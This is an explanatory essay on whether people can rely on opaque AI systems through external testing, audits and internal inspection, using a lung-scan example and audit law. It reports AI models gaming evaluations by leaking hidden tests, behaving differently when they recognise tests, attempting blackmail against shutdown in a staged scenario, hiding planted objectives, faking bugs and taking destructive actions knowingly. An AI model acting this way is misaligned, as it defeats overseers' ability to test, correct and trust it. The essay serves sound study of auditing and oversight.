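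The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not, although the formula could have helped them spot the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result. The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no true price, but people who worked without a model also gave estimates lower than the model's.

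Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual layout. Participants in the first two experiments also had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, which may have led those with the formula to calculate it. The later experiments support the overload explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out any unusual layout, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

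These results do not refute Rudin's argument, because she recommends readable models partly for finding faults in the models. A developer who sees that every bathroom adds $350,000 can ask how the model will price a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom before anyone has to price one. The participants, by contrast, were members of the public with a dozen flats to price, and a note about the flat helped them where the formula had not.

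## Relying on an opaque system through outside testing and audit

Seeing how a model works does not guarantee that people will catch its mistakes, as the experiments on flat prices showed. A hospital can also judge its risk score from the outside, by checking how often the score is right, what happens to patients whose doctors use it, and how carefully the maker tests and updates it. Such checks can provide external assurance, which means grounds for relying on a system that come from how the system and its maker behave and require no account of its internal workings.

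### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have given lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that patients got better.

Doctors have also believed plausible explanations that were false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The organisers stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer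 and died at a higher rate than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

Defenders of opaque medical AI argue from this history that a careful test of results is often better evidence in medicine than a theory about how they arise. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand, so their explanations deserve great weight, but medical knowledge of causes is less complete. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it will miss cancers it could have found. This is a strong argument against always requiring an explanation, but an explanation can still help when one is available, as it did when the doctor in the biopsy example avoided a needless procedure.

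### Reliability as a reason for belief

The philosophical version of the argument starts from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

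Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. They accept Humphreys's point that no human can follow every step of a large computation. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is nevertheless justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for that:

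- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks that the model matches the world. For the lung system, an engineer might verify that each score reaches the right patient's file, and then validate the scores by checking that about 30 per cent of patients who score 30 per cent turn out to have cancer.
- Robustness analysis. If models with different structures agree on a result, it is less likely to be an artifact of one model. Durán and Formanek's example is a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one of which represents individual Italians while the other links whole populations by travel.
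- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

On Goldman's theory, the espresso drinker is justified if the machine is reliable, even if she has no reason to think so. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods that establish reliability. A simulation that needs random numbers, for instance, is only as good as the program that generates them. But the methods used to check that program need support too, and Durán and Formanek say they can't answer where the chain ends. In practice, a hospital stops when further checking is unlikely to reveal enough to justify the expense. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the philosophical problem.

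Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right because a reliable system produced it. They are sceptical of programs meant to reveal a black box's workings. A heatmap comes from a second program, and a doctor who cannot see how that program works is still relying on a black box. They are inconsistent about how much transparency matters. They present their theory as not requiring it, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

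They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning, and no amount of testing the system would show which of them is weighing the risks correctly. Testing also could not show how high a risk should be before a doctor orders a biopsy.

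### The record and the patient

In their later *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma note that several critics worried about the merits of their theory as an alternative to transparency. One difficulty is that a system's track record supports predictions only about similar cases. Durán and Jongsma observe that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. The New York record would therefore have given a doctor in Copenhagen only a poor reason to trust the system.

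The difficulty remains within a single hospital. Suppose 5 per cent of patients have scarred lungs, and the lung system is right for only 40 per cent of them and 97 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94 per cent, but a doctor who relied on that figure for a patient with scarred lungs would greatly overestimate the chance that the system was right.

A reliabilist can reply that she should use the record for patients with scarred lungs instead. That is good advice, but it is hard to know how narrow the group should be. Her patient may also be unusually young, have a smooth nodule and have had his scan on an old machine. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 50 with scarred lungs. If the system was right about 20 of them, its accuracy would be 40 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Perhaps two or three of the 50 would match her patient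 in every respect, and she could learn almost nothing from their results. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Each result belongs to many groups of cases, and the system is more reliable in some than in others.

The same problem affects trust in people, since no surgeon has a track record of operating on exactly this patient. It limits how much a track record can show about a single case, but it does not defeat reliabilism. The doctor can use the record to decide how much weight to give the score before she looks for anything unusual about the patient. If she then finds that a measurement came from the wrong nodule, she has evidence about this case that is not in the system's average results.

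### What a run of successes proves

Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the system takes a measurement from the wrong nodule, and checks *n* scans without finding an instance. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Therefore *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

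*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the hospital can put the failure rate below about 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, which will take about four years if the hospital reads 20 scans a day and a radiologist checks every measurement. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the hospital then needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

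The bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* tests with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero.

### When the arithmetic stops applying

The bound depends on conditions that are easy to break without noticing. If the 30,000 scans come from 3,000 patients with ten scans each, and the fault depends on a patient's anatomy, the hospital has in effect run only 3,000 trials, and its bound is 1 in 1,000. Testers of language models face the same problem when they ask one question in many wordings.

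The trials must also resemble the cases in which doctors will use the system. A new scanner, a different hospital or a change in who comes for scans can make the trials unrepresentative, and so can the system's own influence on care. For example, a neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network would have passed a test on other records from the same hospitals. But if doctors had used its predictions to decide who needed intensive care, they would have withheld from patients with asthma the treatment that made the predictions accurate.

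The system also has to stay the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of a leading AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. A hospital that learns of an update only afterwards may be relying on the record of the previous version.

The bound also holds only if someone recognises each failure. If the radiologist notices only half of the wrong measurements, the true bound is 6/*n*. If the right answer takes a year to emerge, or the system is better than the people checking it, nobody may know what share of failures the test has missed. The maker can also invalidate the calculation by reporting only its best run, or by fixing the faults that a test exposed and then reusing the same cases.

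Even a sound bound is a poor guide to the risk from deliberate misuse. An input that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions might come up once in a million ordinary conversations, but a person who finds it can use it every time. Some models may also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which is a reason to look inside them.

### Tests, trials, monitoring and reports

Each part of external assurance makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. Tests before release are the easiest way to find common errors. If the lung system is right about 94 per cent of 1,000 representative patients, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to compare the system with doctors. Testers can also search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Finding none doesn't prove that none exist, because the testers may not have searched hard or skilfully enough.

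These tests generally measure the system alone, but what happens to patients depends on how doctors use it. A randomised trial, which assigns the system to doctors or patients by chance, can measure whether patients are better off overall. Its result includes the effects of overreliance and underreliance as well as the system's own errors. But such trials are large and slow. If doctors miss a cancer in 4 of every 100 patients without the system and in 3 with it, researchers need about 5,300 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They must then wait until the missed cancers come to light, and by then the maker may have replaced the system.

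Monitoring a system in use can reveal changes since the trial, such as a drop in accuracy after the hospital buys a new scanner. But the hospital learns of some errors sooner than others. A biopsy gives a diagnosis within days, so the hospital soon learns which biopsies were needless. If the system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, his cancer may not appear in the records until a later scan, and only if he returns to the same hospital. Early figures can therefore make a system that misses cancers look better than it is. The hospital can reduce this bias by inviting a random sample of low-risk patients for follow-up scans.

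Incident reports can expose problems that nobody thought to test for. If the doctor reports that the system measured the wrong nodule, engineers can search for the same fault at other hospitals. But reports don't give a failure rate, because people report only what they notice, and a doctor who trusts the system too much will notice less. A rise in reports might mean that the system has got worse or that staff have become more careful.

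Auditors can check whether the company that made the system ran the tests it claims to have run, reported the bad results along with the good, and followed its own rules for releasing a model. A well-run company can still release a faulty system, so an audit of its procedures cannot replace a test of the system.

Drug regulation combines most of these parts. Regulators inspect factories, require trials in people before they approve a drug, and collect reports of side effects afterwards. A tablet made next year will contain the same substance as the one in the trial, whereas software that its maker updates every month will differ from the version tested. Aircraft approval is a weaker precedent for relying on tests alone. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/*n* rule a manufacturer would need to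 fly three billion hours without such a failure to show that. It therefore has to rely partly on analysing the design, including how each component can fail and what will take over. That analysis depends on knowing how the aircraft works, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a large neural network.

### Grading an audit

Readers learn little from hearing that an AI company was audited unless they know what the auditor saw. Brundage and his co-authors therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for *frontier* developers, those whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. They give rough cost estimates with, in their words, very high uncertainty.

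| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of the model, some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
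| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and records | Most concealment; major training runs the company did not disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

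Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Nobody can yet carry out the top two levels. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, but Brundage and colleagues openly acknowledge the limits of the lower levels, including that an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value.

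The scale's higher levels also go beyond outside testing. At AAL-1 the auditor mainly tests behaviour and reads documents. At AAL-2 she may use the model's internals to check whether the model is hiding what it can do, and at AAL-3 she has full access to those internals. The proposal therefore treats outside testing as sufficient only for modest claims about leading systems.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company, are also appealing because they would have continuous access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow decisions as people make them, which an evaluator with only a few weeks to study a finished model cannot do. But much depends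 on what the embedded evaluator may examine, whether she can publish without the company's consent, and who can dismiss her.

### Laws on auditing

Both promises are voluntary, but in July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent requirement in California or New York law at the time.

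The Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, each must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any departures and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that violates the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents,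 though the developer can set security and confidentiality rules.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities.

An Illinois audit covers less than a model's overall safety. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, from causes such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Cancers missed by a diagnostic system would fall outside that definition if the harm occurred one patient at a time. Much of the audit checks whether a developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but a developer with undemanding rules might pass more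 easily than one with strict rules.

The trade association NetChoice objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. Supporters of auditing concede part of this. Brundage and his co-authors estimate that the specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI, and they call for accreditation. An auditor does not need a settled science of AI safety to check whether a company kept records or followed its release procedure, so the objection is weaker against compliance audits than against certificates that a model is safe. It is still a reason to worry about the quality of audits, because companies that must have one by a deadline will hire whoever is available.

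California has begun with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary scheme. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, a state agency will oversee independent verification organisations. These must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's (2025) analysis of an earlier draft also mentions minimum standards for any AI audit that state law requires. The two states' approaches could complement each other, because a duty to hire an auditor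 is more useful when there is a way to tell which auditors are competent.

### Who chooses and pays

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid offending the client. Brundage and his co-authors say this arrangement led to rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. AI evaluators also need early access to future models, and a company can deny it to those who embarrass the company.

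The obvious alternatives to having a company pay its own auditor all have drawbacks. Insurers would pay for accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they would pay only for audits of risks they insure. A regulator could pay auditors from a levy on the industry, which would separate the fee from the choice of auditor, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well. Brundage and his co-authors find too little evidence to recommend one funding model for audits in general, but for AAL-3 they insist that someone other than the audited company pay.

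Customers can also pay for testing. Before buying the lung system, a hospital could run it on 1,000 of its own past scans with known diagnoses. The test would cover the hospital's own scanners and patients, though it would not reveal how the maker trains its models. The hospital would also have good reason to want an accurate result.

### A measurement that ranged from 11 to 270 hours

An independent, technically skilled evaluator may still not get a clear result. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

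The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR could score these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
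|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. None of the three ways of counting the cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. If METR leaves the attempts out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. More trials would narrow the confidence intervals but would not settle how to count the cheating. Testers would face a similar problem with a lung-scan system that guessed a diagnosis from the name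 of the cancer clinic printed on the image.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on trusting the company being assessed.

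The terms of METR's evaluation also limit what outsiders can infer from it. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it understood this review to cover only confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

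METR found the cheating reassuring in one way, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, which suggests that the company would also detect something worse. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who tests a model only before its release cannot tell whether it misbehaves less or hides its misbehavior better, and METR says that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

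## When the internal workings must be inspected

Anyone who audits an AI system starts by running it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least enough access to do this. An auditor can repeat the test as often as she likes, the method works on any kind of model, and the results come from the system itself. The paper then discusses when an auditor needs more access.

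Internal inspection means examining a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity or its training data to find out why it behaves as it does. It usually takes more skill than outside testing, and the maker has to allow it, so a hospital or a regulator needs a reason to ask for it. There are four likely reasons:

- Tests cannot cover the situations in which people will use the system.
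- The system may act differently when it detects a test.
- The system may be right for a reason that will stop holding.
- Someone must find the cause of a fault and repair it.

Even then, a better outside test is sometimes enough.

### Situations that tests cannot cover

A hospital can roughly match its trials to the lung scans it will see, as the 3/*n* rule requires, but a chatbot's maker cannot, because people can type anything. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that testers can only guess which of the vast number of possible inputs matter. Outside tests therefore cannot reliably find unusual failures, such as those that occur only when someone crafts an input to defeat a model's safeguards. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can discover such inputs only by trial, whereas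 looking inside the model might let developers block all of them systematically.

That remains a hope, but access to the parameters already speeds up the search for failures. Suppose a scan has a million pixels, and a tester wants to know how a small change in each one would affect the risk score. Without the parameters, she has to change the pixels one at a time, which takes a million runs. With them, she can calculate all the effects at once by working backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few runs. She can then change the image in the direction that increases the error most, and repeat. Casper and colleagues argue that a system that withstands attacks of this kind deserves more confidence than one tested only by attacks that don't use the parameters.

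The hospital may not need to inspect the system's internal workings. It can limit the system's use to match the tests, for example by accepting scans only from the two machines it has tested and sending patients with scarred lungs straight to a radiologist. A chatbot's maker has no comparable way to limit what people ask, so the case for inspection is stronger for chatbots. But even a search for errors that uses the model's parameters starts from particular inputs, and it may find a bad error but miss the worst one.

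### Tests that a system can recognise

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also describes the results of outside audits as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only until the test was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, so in that case a better outside test was enough.

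Some language models can also tell many tests from real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that the model's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish the two. The company had seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool that can look for such recognition in a model that does not mention it. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Call this list *h* at one layer and *h*′ at the last layer. The researchers calculated how a small change in *h* alters *h*′, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

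*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*.

They then multiplied *J* by the model's activity at a particular moment and converted the result into words the same way the model converts its last layer. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Many of these words never appear in its output. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens.

The researchers tried the lens on a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed words about blackmail and fiction. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns linked to the idea that the scenario was staged. The share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from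 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7 per cent. For the original 180 runs, with no attempts, the 3/*n* rule would have given an upper bound of 1.7 per cent, although the runs came from only six prompts and so were not really independent.

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused because it judged blackmail to be wrong. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also has doubts about the method. In his commentary in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he notes that suppressing those patterns may only stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects that some of the effect is real. The difference matters less to an auditor, because in either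 case the model's clean record depended partly on it treating the scenario as a test.

Anthropic had already found something similar in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), inhibiting the model's internal recognition that it is being tested modestly increased some forms of bad behaviour.

Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to score how strongly a model's activity indicated that it was in a test, then compared eleven sets of test prompts with versions rewritten to read like real use. The average score fell for all eleven sets, and significantly so for eight. Rewriting reduced recognition but did not eliminate it, and an outside tester who saw only the model's output would have had trouble learning this if the output didn't mention the test.

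The nearest equivalent of Volkswagen's road test is monitoring the model in real use. This works well for frequent, minor faults that the maker can correct. It works poorly for disastrous behavior that occurs only in rare circumstances, because monitoring can't reveal it until it happens.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk made accurate predictions as long as doctors kept giving those patients extra care. According to a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, researchers noticed the asthma pattern in a second model, which was trained on the same records but consisted of readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death. The researchers decided against using the network on patients, even though it was more accurate, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had spotted.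 In 2015, Caruana's team trained a more accurate readable model that showed the asthma pattern and let experts correct it.

An outside test could have found the pattern too. A tester can take one patient's record, change the entry for asthma from "no" to "yes", and see whether the predicted risk falls. If a record has 40 yes-or-no entries, she can change each in turn within minutes, and even the 780 possible pairs are manageable. So for data in a table, a thorough outside test may be enough to find such patterns. But whether she changes entries or reads a formula, she also needs a doctor to tell her that the pattern comes from the treatment and would disappear if the treatment changed, because examining the software alone can't show this.

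Images are harder because they have no list of entries to change. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and two colleagues studied systems that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the images of infected and uninfected people from different collections, so a system could do well by learning which collection an image came from. Heatmaps and altered images indicated that the systems relied partly on text markers near the edges of the X-rays and on how patients were positioned. The systems performed much worse on images from other hospitals.

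Testing at another hospital would therefore have exposed these systems without any inspection. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test is not sufficient, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. For example, two hospitals might both X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. A system that relies on the mark will do well at both, but it will fail when one of them starts using the portable machine for everybody.

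Once an engineer suspects the mark, she can run an outside test by covering it and running the system again. Suspecting it is the hard part, and inspecting the system's internal workings can lead her to do so. The outside test can then confirm her suspicion, which also guards against misleading heatmaps. Casper and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the test alone, which is that a developer who knows which cases the auditors will use can correct the system's answers to those cases and leave the faulty reasoning in place.

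### Finding the cause of a fault

When the doctor reports that the lung system has measured the wrong nodule, the engineers still need to find where the error occurred. Suppose that one program finds nodules, a second matches each nodule to last year's scan, and a third calculates the score. From outside, an error in any of the three looks like a bad score. Casper and colleagues note that auditors with only outside access cannot study the parts of a system separately, and compare this to evaluating software without being able to read or change its code.

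In this case, inspection could be quite simple. The engineers might see in the record of intermediate results that the second program matched the nodule to another nodule two centimetres away. They would not need to understand any neural network. If they instead trained the whole system on more examples of the error, they might fix those examples but leave the matching program unreliable in other cases.

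Language models have no such labelled parts, but internal evidence can still show whether a repair works as its designers intended. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to write honest reflections on its conduct when interrupted mid-task. They then asked it for a progress report in situations where an AI agent had faked a software bug, without asking it to reflect. On a scale where 1 is the most dishonest, its average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Suppressing internal patterns linked to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model, so the training had apparently worked mainly through those patterns.

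A second test, in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive users, gave a less clear result. Training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppression raised it to 0.23. But suppression also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so part of the increase was unrelated to the training.

Someone who only wants to know whether the repaired model behaves well on certain cases can test it on those cases. The hospital may not need to know the cause of the fault if it can return to last month's version, but the maker does, because otherwise the next version may have the same fault.

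### What an internal check adds to a passed test

The value of an internal check depends on what the outside tests have already ruled out. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems have a hidden flaw. Sound systems always pass the outside tests, and flawed ones pass 90 per cent of the time. An auditor then runs an internal check that detects 70 per cent of flawed systems and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 systems, 500 of them flawed.

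| | Flawed systems | Sound systems | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Passed the outside tests | 450 | 9,500 | 4.5% |
| Passed, and the internal check is clear | 135 | 9,025 | 1.5% |
| Passed, but the internal check raises an alarm | 315 | 475 | 40% |

The outside tests provide little evidence because flawed systems nearly always pass them. An internal check that raises no alarm cuts the remaining risk by about two-thirds. An alarm raises the risk to 40 per cent, since 315 / (315 + 475) = 0.40. Most alarms are false, so the sensible response is to investigate further.

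Whether the check changes a decision depends on how much risk the hospital accepts. If the hospital would install any system with less than a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, it would go ahead after the outside tests even without the check. The check then changes the decision only when it raises an alarm, which happens for 790 of the 9,950 systems that passed, or about 8 per cent. If the hospital would accept no more than a 2 per cent chance, it would install the system only if the check raised no alarm.

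The example also assumes that the check detects 70 per cent of the flawed systems that had passed the outside tests. If flaws that are hard to provoke are also hard to find by inspection, the check may detect only 30 per cent of those systems, and a clear result then leaves a risk of 3.4 per cent. A new outside test with the same two error rates as the internal check would lower the risk just as much. But if the auditor runs more tests like the first ones, and they catch a tenth of the remaining flawed systems, the risk falls only from 4.5 to 4.1 per cent. Inspection is therefore worth doing when it finds flaws that outside tests tend to miss.

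### Auditing models with planted flaws

To estimate such rates, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors can find it. The results depend on what the auditors may use. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access: the auditor can enter inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access: she also gets some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word.
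- White-box access: she can examine all the parameters and internal activity, and can train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access: she can see how the developer made and tested the system, including its code, documents and training data.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, in early 2024, outside auditors of leading private systems had mostly received black-box access and a few documents.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its parameters and training data found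 the objective, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. The result favours deeper access, but it comes from one model and four teams. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment doesn't show how much examining the model itself helped them.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The agent investigated each version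 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and all three worked without inspecting the target model's internal workings. In each, a second language model wrote varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role in a conversation, for example by giving it plain text to continue.

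Five other tools read or altered the target's internal activity. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the versions that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for the versions with the stronger training. One tool, which pushed the target's activity towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3 per cent across all the versions. It often led targets to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

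The agent sometimes missed a target's behavior even when it had good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder, one of the internal tools, detected activity related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about code and never identified the cheating. The same tool did help with a target that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found that bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool, compared with 1 without it. But it found the bias in 14 attempts with another internal tool, and in 15 with two outside tools.

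These results are a reason not to assume that inspecting a model's internals works better than a good external test. They don't show that internal information is less useful, because the comparison was uneven. The best external tools used a second model to write new prompts, whereas three of the internal tools took their readings from 50 standard prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. And because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model, a figure an auditor would need to fill in the table above with real data.

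### What internal evidence has added in practice

Companies have begun to use internal evidence when they assess their models before release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company could learn this from the model's behaviour, but it also reported, based on internal analyses, that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. If a model does not register that an action breaks a rule, its developers can try to teach it the rule, but that is unlikely to be enough if the model registers the violation and acts anyway.

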